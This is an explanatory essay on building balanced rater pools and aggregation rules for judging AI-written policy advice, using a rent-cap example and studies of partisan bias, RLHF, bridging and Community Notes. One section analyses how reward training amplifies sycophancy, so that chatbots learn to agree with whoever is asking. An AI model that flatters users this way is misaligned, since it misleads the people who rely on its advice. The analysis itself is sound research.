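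The dispute about rationality matters less for averaging than for psychology, because equal and opposite effects cancel whether they come from prejudice or from sound reasoning about uncertain sources. A page with the opposite conclusion would give the landlord 62% and the tenant 26%, so both pages average 44%. But averaging also removes whatever the landlord or the tenant really knew.

Later evidence mostly suggests that the two sides are about equally biased. Guay and Johnston (2022), in *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, identified weaknesses in the earlier studies and tested the idea that conservatives are less open to unwelcome information because they have a greater need for certainty. Conservatives reported a greater need for certainty, but Guay and Johnston found little evidence that they reasoned with more bias, and none that the need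 for certainty increased bias. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A replication of Ideological asymmetries and the determinants of politically motivated reasoning*, checked the analysis for four possible problems and found that the results held up.

Some researchers still see a difference between the two sides. *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior* summarises studies in which conservatives looked for less new evidence than liberals did, including a game in which players decided whether to approach unfamiliar objects that could help or harm them. Raters on the officials' panel mark a page they are given, so this finding has little bearing on them unless they look things up. *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, which uses data from ten European countries, reports no consensus on whether liberals and conservatives are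 equally inclined to reject science that conflicts with their identity.

Even if left and right are equally biased on average, supporters and opponents of a rent cap may not be, because they are different groups and a person's bias on one subject only weakly predicts their bias on another. In the first sample of Stolp and colleagues, people's bias scores for climate and security correlated at only 0.35. The meta-analysis therefore justifies starting with equal halves when the officials know nothing about how biased each side is, but not assuming that no bias remains after averaging.

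### If one side is right

Giving each side half the seats can look like false balance, or treating a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals. Someone might object that if opponents of the cap are right, they should supply more than half the pool. This objection assumes that one side is right, that its members judge the pages better, and that better judges should have more seats.

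The assumption that one side is right fits factual claims, such as whether a rent cap would slow building in this city. It fits recommendations less well, because they also depend on values. The teacher and the surveyor in the earlier example agreed about what the cap would do but disagreed about whether cheaper rent was worth having fewer flats. Neither made a factual mistake that would justify giving the other's side more seats on the panel.

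Being right also doesn't make someone a good judge. Ditto et al. distinguish how accurate people's beliefs are from how they handle information. One side may have less accurate beliefs because it judges evidence unfairly, or because it has seen worse evidence and judged it fairly. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites an estimate that over 90% of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 US election favoured Trump. A person can also hold a true belief only because their friends do, and then accept any page that agrees with it. If people notice faults most readily in arguments they dislike, a pool filled with people who are right would be poor at telling good pages from bad ones when both reach the right conclusion.

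The objection is much stronger if the quality of advice includes reaching the right conclusion. Suppose the cap would harm the city, so that of two equally well-argued pages, the one against the cap deserves a 7 and the one for it deserves a 5. With a strength of 1, opponents give exactly those scores and supporters give the reverse. A balanced pool therefore gives both pages a 6, because balancing cancels the opponents' knowledge along with the supporters' error. A pool with 80% opponents would give them 6.6 and 5.4, which are closer to the scores they deserve.

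The officials can't use this advantage unless they know which side is right. If each rater's effect equals the credit a page deserves for being right, the pool with the smallest expected squared error has a share of supporters equal to the probability the officials give to supporters being right. At 50% the best pool is half supporters, and at 90% it is 90% supporters. If raters add twice as many points as they should, the best share at 90% falls to 70%, because each extra supporter now adds more error along with the knowledge.

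So equal halves are the best choice when nobody can tell which side is right. An unequal split based on the 90% relies on the officials' own prior view. If officials who favour the cap fill the panel with supporters, the panel will prefer the page for the cap, and the officials may mistake the result for independent support for their view. They should have a reason for the 90% that opponents of the cap would also accept, such as a forecasting record or a published trial.

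This defence of equal halves fails when there is good reason to favour one side. Medical researchers have good evidence that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism, but a panel split evenly between people who accept this and people who don't could give the same score to a page that gets it right and a page that gets it wrong. Baron and Jost are right to demand a standard of accuracy in cases like this, because one exists and the officials should use it. When a page mixes settled facts with open questions, the officials can have specialists check the facts and ask the panel to judge the rest.

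Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question is open. If 1% of people hold a view, officials can still recruit enough of them to fill half a panel. A landlords' association or a tenants' union may also have an interest in claiming that a question is still open when the evidence has gone against it. Somebody outside the pool has to decide which questions deserve a balanced pool.

### Choosing between two pages

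Developers often ask raters to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. With a mirrored pair, the votes from the two halves of a balanced pool can then cancel almost completely. Suppose the page for the cap is one point better, and the prior-agreement effect has a strength of 1.5 on both sides. The effect raises one page's score by 1.5 points and lowers the other's by 1.5, so it changes the gap between them by 3 points. Supporters would score the page for the cap 1 + 3 = 4 points higher than the other page, and opponents would score it 3 − 1 = 2 points lower. If everyone picks the page they would score higher, the vote is 50–50 even though the page for the cap is better.

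People don't choose so consistently. A common model sets the probability of picking an answer at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap), which is 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. Under this model, supporters pick the page for the cap 98% of the time and opponents 12%, for an average of 55%. Raters with no prior view would pick it 73% of the time. The officials would need about 90 choices from the balanced pool to be reasonably sure the result wasn't a tie, compared with about 14 from people without prior views. If raters had scored the pages instead, the averages would have shown the full one-point gap.

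Asking raters to choose between two pages works better when both pages recommend the same thing. A supporter of the cap adds 1.5 points to each of two pages that favor it, so the bonus cancels and the choice depends only on quality and noise. The officials can use such choices to rank the pages that favor the cap and, separately, the pages that oppose it, but they still need scores to compare the two groups.

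Unequal strengths also need a different correction when raters choose between pages instead of scoring them. Suppose supporters of the cap have a strength of 1.5, opponents have 0.5, and the two pages are equally good. Supporters then pick the page for the cap 95% of the time and opponents pick it 27% of the time, so a balanced pool prefers it 61% to 39%. The pool would need about 34% supporters to produce a tie, compared with 25% when raters give scores. A choice records which page a rater prefers but not by how much, so the stronger side has less influence than it would with scores.

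With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers the raters see. Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), studied a single model fitted to choices made by people with different hidden views. The model gives each answer one number and predicts choices from the differences between numbers. They proved that it ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives.

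Suppose the officials have a page for the cap, a two-sided page and a page against it. The panel has equal numbers of supporters and opponents. Every supporter ranks the pages in that order, and every opponent ranks them in reverse. If each ranking gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, all three pages get the same total. Every head-to-head vote is also 50–50. Training a model on these rankings would not teach it to favor any of the pages.

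Now suppose someone adds a weaker page for the cap, which both sides rank just below the original one.

| Page | Points from a supporter | Points from an opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original page for the cap | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Weaker page for the cap | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two-sided page | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Page against the cap | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The original page for the cap now wins because everyone prefers it to the new page, although no rater has changed their mind about it. A page can therefore win because a chatbot happens to produce many weak answers with the same recommendation, even with equal numbers of raters on each side. The officials should balance the set of answers as well as the pool of raters.

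### How training enlarges a small tilt

Developers use the fitted model to train a chatbot, and this training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The fitted model gives each answer a score, called its reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) model training as multiplying the original chatbot's probability of giving each answer by e^(pressure × reward), then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Pressure is how strongly the developer favours high rewards over staying close to the original chatbot.

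The balanced pool with strengths of 1.5 and 0.5 preferred the page for the cap 61% to 39%. To predict those choices, the fitted model must give that page a reward 0.45 higher than the other page. If the chatbot originally recommended the cap half the time, training changes its answers as follows.

| Training pressure | Share of answers recommending the cap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 79% |
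| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

The two pages are equally good throughout. A pool that was only slightly lopsided has produced a chatbot that almost always recommends the cap.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Training makes any feature of an answer more common exactly when answers that have it tend to get larger multipliers. The size of the change also depends on how mixed the chatbot's answers were before training. At a pressure of 5, a chatbot that recommended the cap 2% of the time would recommend it 16% of the time after training, a smaller shift than the one from 50% to 90%. A chatbot that always gave the same recommendation would not change.

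Under light training pressure, only the average reward for each kind of answer matters, but under heavy pressure a few extreme rewards can outweigh the rest. Suppose every answer against the cap has a reward of 0. Of the answers for it, 1 in 100 has a reward of 5 and the rest have −0.1, so their average is slightly below 0. If the chatbot starts with an even split, a pressure of 0.1 lowers the share of answers recommending the cap to slightly below 50%. A pressure of 1 raises it to about 70%, because the multiplier for the rare answers is 148. So even if a balanced pool of raters removes the average tilt, the chatbot may still develop a tilt under heavy pressure.

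Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions with known answers, in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a chatbot write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions, and the corrections had the higher average on the rest. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

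They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any agreeing answer, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the rent-cap example, a penalty of 0.45 on pages that favour the cap would keep the chatbot at 50%. The remedy is theoretical and depends on software that can reliably detect agreement, including implied agreement. The penalty also applies only when the user's view is false, and nobody can say whether a minister who favours the cap is wrong.

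A balanced pool of raters can still favour answers that agree with the user if people rate answers to their own questions. A tenant may prefer answers that agree with tenants, and a landlord answers that agree with landlords, so the reward can favour agreement on both sides of an issue. When a supporter of rent caps asks whether rents need a cap, an answer that agrees with the view behind the question also agrees with the rater, and the same is true when an opponent asks why caps fail. If the rater's side and the answer's direction are each coded as +1 for supporting caps and −1 for opposing them, their product is +1 for every agreeing answer, so the bias does not cancel when the two sides are averaged.

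When raters in a balanced pool judge their own questions, the remaining bias in favour of agreeing answers is the average of the two sides' strengths instead of half the difference. If both sides have a strength of 1, the bias is a full point, whereas it would be zero if the raters judged other people's questions. The chatbot learns to agree with whoever is asking, although the data contain as many supporters as opponents. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes chatbots more sycophantic when the person who writes the question also rates the answers. They didn't test the conjecture, but it follows the same logic as the model. To avoid this, a developer can give each question to raters from both sides, chosen without regard to who asked it.

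Independent raters may still favor answers that agree with the asker. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that people may prefer a supportive answer to someone else's question, even when they don't share that person's view, because it seems kinder. If supporters and opponents both do this, the bias is shared and averaging the two sides doesn't remove it. Suppose the minister's question began by saying that a cap seemed fair. The officials could remove that sentence before showing the question to the raters, who would then have less reason to reward a page for taking the minister's side.

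## Combining the two sides' scores, and what each rule rewards

Once the officials have one average score from supporters of the cap and another from opponents, they have to combine them. The obvious choice is to take the midpoint, but they could also use the lower score or pick the page on which the sides differ least. These rules can produce different winners from the same ratings. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* has enough data to show how, and it proposes a rule of its own.

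### How two sides rated eight kinds of answer

The researchers chose 20 American policy issues where people's values differ, such as abortion, gun control and a carbon tax. For each issue they collected ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Two were neutral, and the other eight leaned for or against the policy, mildly or strongly.

Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of up to 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models, written with almost no instructions. GPT-5.4 wrote the mirrored pair of one-sided answers described earlier, and then a two-sided answer based on them. The researchers told it to write a brief opening, shorten both cases to the same length and close with the trade-offs, without taking a side. Half of the two-sided answers put the case for the policy first.

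Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer or the AI behind it, which gives 208,152 ratings (7,434 × 4 × 7) but only 29,736 separate readings. The two sides are defined by people's positions on each issue, not by party. The approval scores come from the statement "I approve of this AI response", rated from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

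The table gives average approval across the 20 issues. The last three columns apply simple rules to the two sides' scores. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Two-sided | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
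| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On this scale 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so both sides approved of the two-sided answer only mildly. But each side rated it only 0.06 below an answer that argued that side's case.

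The loss was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when they read the two-sided answer instead of the conservative one, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funds to social services. Since both cases were the same length, the researchers think these people objected to the other side's case appearing at all. Equal length doesn't make two cases equally strong, but some participants did object to the other side being included. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

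Raters considered an answer arguing their own position about as fair as one that gave both positions. On average, their agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for the two-sided answer. This fits Rathje, Ye and colleagues' finding that people see chatbots that agree with them as unbiased.

### Four rules for the same scores

With a plain average, the two one-sided answers tie at 0.61 and the two-sided answer scores highest, at about 0.69. A balanced pool should produce a tie between mirrored answers of equal quality.

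If the officials take the lower of the two scores, the result depends only on the side that likes the answer less. The two-sided answer then gets 0.68 and the one-sided answers get 0.48 and 0.47, so the two-sided answer's lead grows from 0.08 to 0.20.

If the officials look for the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, the two-sided answer ties with Grok's default, even though both sides liked Grok's answers less. The gap alone doesn't distinguish an answer that both sides like from one that both find mediocre, and a blank answer would probably have just as small a gap.

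Grok's small gap is also partly due to averaging. Its answers pleased the liberal side more on some issues, such as abortion, and the conservative side more on others, such as deportation, and these leanings offset each other. When the researchers took the lower score on each issue and then averaged across issues, Grok's figure fell from 0.60 to 0.56, while the two-sided answer's fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. The officials should therefore apply their chosen rule to each question before averaging.

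The researchers' own rule, maximum equal approval, has two steps. The first discards every answer that another answer beats outright. One answer beats another outright if one side approves of it more and the other side approves of it at least as much. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. The second step picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. In the table, the two-sided answer beats the defaults of Grok and Gemini outright, and Claude's default beats Llama's. Five answers remain, and the rule picks the two-sided one because it has the smallest gap.

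The researchers applied the rule to each issue separately. The two-sided answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won 12. GPT's and Gemini's default answers won three each, and Claude's won two. A one-sided answer never won. The two-sided answer also won 12 issues when the researchers measured the gap as a ratio, and when they replaced the gap with the lower of the two scores.

In theory, the choice of measure should matter little. Suppose the possible answers to a question differ by small changes of wording. The frontier is the set of answers where one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. If it runs without breaks from an answer that one side approves of more to an answer that the other side approves of more, the two approvals must be equal at exactly one point. On the frontier, the smallest difference between the approvals, the ratio closest to one and the highest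 lower score all occur at that point.

The officials have only 32 pages to choose from, and with so few the rules can disagree. Suppose supporters of the cap give one page 8 and opponents give it 6.2, while another page gets 6 from supporters and 6.4 from opponents. Neither page scores higher with both sides. The first has the better average (7.1 to 6.2) and the better lower score (6.2 to 6), but the second has the smaller gap, so it wins under maximum equal approval. Choosing it lowers the supporters' score by 2 points and raises the opponents' by 0.2. To avoid this, the officials could replace the rule's second step with a comparison of the lower scores, as the researchers did in one of their checks.

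Chance also affects these rules more than it affects an average. With five raters on each side whose scores vary by about 1.5 points, each side's average has a typical error of 0.67. A page that both sides like equally would show an average gap of about 0.76 points, and the lower of its two scores would be about 0.38 points too low on average. This error grows with fewer raters, so a page with fewer raters would tend to lose to an equally good page with more. The officials should give every page the same number of raters, and with only ten they should treat small gaps as noise.

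None of the simple rules corrects for unequal strengths. In the earlier example, where supporters had a strength of 1.5 and opponents 0.5, the plain average put the page for the cap one point ahead of an equally good page against it. Taking each page's lower score leaves the same one-point lead, with 5.5 for the page in favour (from opponents) and 4.5 for the page against (from supporters). The gap between the two sides' scores is 2 points for both pages, but it would still be 2 if one of them deserved an 8.

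Equal approval is also open to the objection, made by critics of formal equality, that treating unequal groups alike preserves the stronger group's advantage. The researchers answer that equal approval gives smaller groups more weight than their numbers would, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side has more power. The first answer suits a poor minority better than it suits landlords, who are few but own the flats. A rule that needs landlords' approval as much as tenants' gives landlords a veto that their numbers would not. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the officials want to measure good advice or to find a policy that both groups can live with.

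### When both sides see the same slant

The smallest-gap rule treats a difference in approval as a sign that the answer leans. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people about lean directly. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 AI models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments. Their list of topics guided the choice of issues in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

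In this survey, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. They judged one widely used model to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. The two sides' judgments would have cancelled in a balanced pool if Republicans had seen a leftward slant in answers that Democrats thought slanted right. Psychologists have often found this pattern with news reports, which strong partisans on both sides tend to see as biased against them.

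Averaging the two parties' scores doesn't remove a slant that both report. The researchers argue that respondents were not mistaking facts for partisanship, because the topics depend on values and people in both parties and independents saw a slant. Respondents may still have arrived expecting chatbots to lean left, which would be a shared bias. A person can also recognise a slant and like it. Liberals gave GPT's default answers an approval score of 0.72, and a Democrat in the other survey might have said similar answers leaned left.

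For the officials, then, approval and perceived slant are separate questions. If tenants and landlords both say that a page leans towards the cap, that is much better evidence of a lean than the landlords' low scores alone. Their agreement doesn't show that the page is wrong, because a page that recommends the cap is supposed to lean that way.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, people saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Training a model on such judgments would therefore reward ambivalence.

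### Inferring viewpoints from past ratings

Bridging, another way to combine opposing ratings, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and others rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. The system estimates raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, without asking about their politics.

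Meta's *Community Notes*, the guide to a similar scheme, illustrates the idea with three people who rate notes on football videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes helpful, while Maria rates all five not helpful. Alex and Harshita probably think alike, and Maria probably thinks differently. If Maria and Alex later agree on a note, their agreement is better evidence of the note's quality than agreement between Alex and Harshita would be.

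X's system codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits this formula to millions of them:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

This is almost the same as the earlier model of a score. The note's helpfulness corresponds to quality, the rater's viewpoint to side and strength combined, and the note's viewpoint to direction. The officials would learn each rater's side by asking, whereas X estimates every term on the right from the ratings alone, choosing the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings.

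The fitting also penalises large values, which stops the system from drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. In the version that *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted to 212.9 million ratings, the penalty on leniency and helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The system therefore attributes disagreement to viewpoint where it can. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a note that divides people gets a large viewpoint term and a small helpfulness term, while a note that people with different viewpoints all like gets the reverse.

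Unlike a majority vote, the formula can give a helpfulness of 0 to a note that most raters call Helpful. Suppose the overall average is 0.5, every rater is equally lenient, and raters' viewpoints are +1 or −1. Nine people at +1 rate a note Helpful (1) and one person at −1 rates it Not Helpful (0). Ignoring the penalties, the formula fits these ratings perfectly with a note viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0, since 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 for the raters at +1 and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for the rater at −1. If all ten rate a second note Helpful, its helpfulness is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0.

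X once decided by majority, showing a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). The first note in the example would have passed with 90%. On 28 February 2022 the site switched to the formula, and a note's helpfulness must now reach 0.40. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method under the scheme's old name, used that cut-off. Bertani and colleagues still give it for the core model, as do Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Auditing the Auditors*. The two 2026 papers give different cut-offs for labelling a note Not Helpful, −0.08 and −0.05.

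The live system has more conditions than the formula. Andreou and Sirivianos list a minimum number of helpful ratings, filters on raters and on the reasons they give, and a requirement that the note's own viewpoint score stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The system also places everyone on a single line of disagreement.

In the example, a helpfulness of 0.40 means that the two sides' ratings average 0.9. To reach that score, even if everyone on one side rates the note Helpful, the other side must average at least 0.8. If the officials rated pages this way, and supporters rated the page for the cap Helpful (1) while opponents rated it Somewhat Helpful (0.5), its helpfulness would be 0.25 and it would fail.

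One advantage of bridging for the officials is that it doesn't depend on what raters claim about their views. Someone who falsely claimed to oppose the cap to get a place on the panel would be exposed when he rated pages as supporters do. Bridging also copes with unequal numbers, since the nine people on one side in the example didn't outvote the one on the other. But it needs many ratings per person. Meta counts contributors' ratings only after they have submitted ten, and the officials' raters would read only eight pages each. The viewpoints it infers from ratings also may not be about rents. Bertani and colleagues warn against reading them as direct measures of ideology, and on the officials' panel they could reflect a preference for long pages.

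Bridging also does not settle which side is more biased. The officials faced the same ambiguity with a mirrored pair. Adding the same amount to every rater's viewpoint, and adjusting each page's helpfulness to match, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Only the penalties favour one interpretation over another, and they are not based on any information about rent caps.

Evidence that bridging selects better notes is still thin. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the switch to bridging and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the sample was so small that chance could explain the difference. After the switch, ratings became less divided into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 0.32 to 0.39. The researchers could not rule out other causes, because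 X was changing in other ways at the time.

Rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome can also distort their ratings. In September 2022 X introduced a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's final status, and new contributors need enough points before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained had moved closer to the centre. New people joining could explain some of this, but the researchers found that existing users shifted more than newcomers. If the officials paid landlords a bonus for matching the panel's final score, landlords would soon learn to guess what tenants would accept.

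### Bridging on text written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which people rate like any others. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these systems, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes rated Helpful in four weeks of June 2026 while using 22% of the ratings. The researchers work on Community Notes and built the Community Writer, so they are reporting on their own product.

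The system uses the judgments of people who disagree to train and filter the AI writers. Each AI writer's daily note limit rises with its success rate, which is the number of notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by the total. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. X also scores a new writer's first 50 notes with a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful because it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. The Community Writer uses the same model to choose among its drafts.

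Those incentives suit notes that correct a fact, such as a note saying that a photograph is from 2014, because they need no opinion and people on both sides can check them. But if a minister asks for a recommendation on whether to introduce a rent cap, a filter that screens out opinions would remove the part the minister wanted. The success of AI-written notes is therefore weak evidence of how bridging would work on advice.

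### When the minister wants a recommendation

Rules that reward approval from both sides favor pages that recommend nothing. Suppose one page recommends the cap and deserves a 7, and a two-sided page deserves a 6 because it leaves the minister's question unanswered. Each side's views shift its score for the recommending page by 1.5 points, so supporters give it 8.5 and opponents give it 5.5. Both sides give the two-sided page a 6, so its lower score is 6, compared with 5.5 for the recommending page.

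| Rule | Recommending page | Two-sided page | Winner | Lead in quality the recommending page needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 6 | Recommending page | Any |
| Lower score | 5.5 | 6 | Two-sided page | More than 1.5 points |
| Smallest gap | 3 | 0 | Two-sided page | No lead is enough |
| Maximum equal approval | Gap of 3 | Gap of 0 | Two-sided page | At least 1.5 points |

The 1.5 points represent the strength of the prior-agreement effect. The more the panel cares about rents, the better a recommendation has to be to outscore a page that doesn't make one. If the officials used one of the last three rules to choose between AI systems, they would tend to pick the system that made the fewest recommendations.

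Maximum equal approval was designed to produce AI systems that people on all sides will keep trusting as a source of information, not to judge advice on decisions. The proposal explicitly does not require every AI to be neutral. Participants in the study imagined someone asking a chatbot a question, and none had a decision to make. Approval from both sides is a sensible aim for a chatbot that millions of people consult about abortion, but a minister consults an adviser for help making a choice.

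There is still a case for the two-sided page. If the choice depends on how many new flats are worth giving up for cheaper rent, elected ministers should arguably make it and an adviser should set out the consequences. But the adviser can do that and still make a conditional recommendation, such as adopting the cap if the minister would accept 200 fewer new flats a year to save the average tenant £50 a month. The minister can act on this, and a landlord could accept it without sharing the minister's values.

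*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways for an AI system to approximate neutrality. It can refuse to answer, or avoid the question with a related fact, such as giving the ages of schoolchildren when asked how much of a budget should go to schools. Both responses would do well under the smallest-gap rule. Setting out all reasonable views is more informative, but it makes the answer longer and may present weak positions as equal to strong ones. Fisher and colleagues also suggest giving a biased answer and labelling it as such. That comes closest to what the minister needs, because the page could recommend the cap and state the values behind the recommendation.

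The simplest protection is for the officials to set aside pages that don't answer the question, then compare the rest by their average or lower score. They can also tell raters that the minister asked for a recommendation, and ask them how much each page would help someone who had to decide, rather than whether they approve of it.

### Whether the two-sided answer is better or just less disliked

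The two-sided answer in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also scored highest on the plain average, which does not itself penalize one-sided answers. Two different explanations fit the scores. The figures here are from the conservative raters. The liberals' scores are all 0.01 higher, so the calculations work out the same way.

Under the first account, the two-sided answer is better. It deserves 0.68, while a one-sided answer deserves 0.605, the midpoint between the 0.74 that conservatives gave their own side's case and the 0.47 they gave the other side's. Agreeing with an answer raises a rater's score by 0.135, and disagreeing lowers it by the same amount.

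According to the second account, all the answers are equally good and deserve 0.68. People add only 0.06 for a case they agree with but take off 0.21 for one they don't. The two-sided answer wins because nobody has to read a page that argues only the other side's case. A limit at the top of the scale, like the one that made Trump's and Clinton's supporters look unequally biased, could also make the amount added smaller than the amount taken off.

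Ratings from people with no prior view could show which account is right. They would give a two-sided answer 0.68 under either account, and a one-sided answer about 0.605 under the first but 0.68 under the second. The study had no such raters, because everyone had to choose one of two positions on each issue. The officials could recruit some, though neutral raters have the drawbacks described earlier.

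The one-sided answers also stated their arguments as facts, while the two-sided ones acknowledged several perspectives and ended with the trade-offs. Some of the two-sided answers' lead may therefore come from their more modest tone, which a one-sided answer could also have.

Participants' written comments suggest that two-sided answers appealed to people more for their fairness than for their evidence. An AI model sorted the comments on answers that people had rated highly. Among these comments, 66% of those on two-sided answers praised balanced presentation, compared with 14% of those on one-sided answers. Comments on two-sided answers were less likely to praise factual accuracy (13%, compared with 26% for one-sided answers) or a reasoned position (9%, compared with 26%). One participant liked a default answer on gun control because it "immediately stated it's answer without trying to sugar-coat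 it". These percentages cover only comments from people who liked an answer, and many of those who liked one-sided answers presumably agreed with them.

Two-sided answers received a low average rating in 4% of readings, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. They also received high ratings more often, at 42% compared with 34%. When people disliked a two-sided answer, 20% of their comments complained about clarity or coherence, compared with 6% for one-sided answers.

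None of the study's eight answers was written to set out both sides and then make a recommendation, so the study lacks the comparison that would help most. The officials could commission pages that do this and test them on a balanced pool of raters, keeping the evidence and tone the same in every version.

| Version | Sets out both cases | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Case for the cap | No | For |
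| Case against the cap | No | Against |
| Both cases, then for | Yes | For |
| Both cases, then against | Yes | Against |
| Both cases only | Yes | None |

Two of the versions set out both cases and then make a recommendation. If they average about the same score as the two-sided page, which makes no recommendation, raters value hearing both cases and don't mind a conclusion. If they score much lower, raters are marking down the recommendation itself, and the officials should not take the two-sided page's higher score as a sign of better advice.

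Supporters' scores can show whether people dislike the other side's case as such. Supporters would read two pages that both recommend the cap, one giving only the case for it and the other adding the landlords' case. If they score the fuller page lower, the landlords' case has lowered its score, as the other side's case seems to have done with conservatives on abortion. If landlords' scores rise by more than supporters' scores fall, adding the landlords' case raises the page's average while the page still recommends the cap.

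The officials would need far more than ten raters for this. If scores vary by 1.5 points within each side, they would need about 140 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two versions. That comes to about 700 people in all if each person reads only one version.

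## Questions on which people disagree along several lines

The teacher and the pensioner in the earlier example both want the rent cap, but for different reasons. The teacher expects it to slow building but puts existing tenants first, while the pensioner puts future tenants first but doubts that building would slow. If the officials sort raters only by position on the cap, the teacher and the pensioner will be on the same side, although they would judge many of the same arguments differently.

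### Supporters and opponents divided among themselves

The officials can split the argument about the cap into three questions: whether it would slow building, whether existing tenants count for more than future ones, and whether the state may set prices. Each question is a line of disagreement with two possible answers, so there are eight combinations. The table gives an invented share of the city for each combination. If people want the cap when at least two of their three answers favour it, these shares produce the 70% support used in the earlier examples.

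| Would the cap slow building? | Who comes first? | May the state set prices? | Position on the cap | Share of the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Existing tenants | Yes | For | 40% |
| No | Existing tenants | No | For | 10% |
| No | Future tenants | Yes | For | 5% |
| Yes | Existing tenants | Yes | For | 15% |
| No | Future tenants | No | Against | 5% |
| Yes | Existing tenants | No | Against | 5% |
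| Yes | Future tenants | Yes | Against | 5% |
| Yes | Future tenants | No | Against | 15% |

Only 40 of every 70 supporters accept the whole case for the rent cap. Half the opponents reject all of it, and the other half accept one part. Some in the second half have no objection to price controls but fear that fewer new flats will be built, while others expect builders to carry on as before but think the state should not set rents.

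A pool with five supporters and five opponents can therefore be one-sided on one of the reasons. If the supporters all think like the teacher and the opponents all think like the surveyor, who opposes the cap because he expects fewer new flats, then all ten raters expect building to slow and have a reason to mark down a page that argues it wouldn't.

The earlier model of a score needs one effect for each line:

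score = quality + leniency + building effect + tenants effect + prices effect + noise

Each effect is strength × position × direction, as before. A rater's position on a line is +1 if their answer favours the cap and −1 if it doesn't. A page's direction on that line is +1 if it argues for the answer that favours the cap, −1 if it argues for the other answer, and 0 if it doesn't discuss the question.

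Suppose a page deserves a 6, argues that building won't slow and that existing tenants come first, and doesn't discuss price-setting. If every strength is 1, the teacher takes off a point for the argument about building and adds one for the argument about tenants, so she gives the page a 6. The pensioner does the reverse and also gives it a 6. Someone who agrees with both arguments gives it an 8, and the surveyor, who disagrees with both, gives it a 4.

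### Balancing each line or every combination

If the effects simply add up, the officials need only marginal balance, meaning equal numbers on both sides of each line of disagreement. Each line's effect then cancels separately, whatever combinations of views people hold, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

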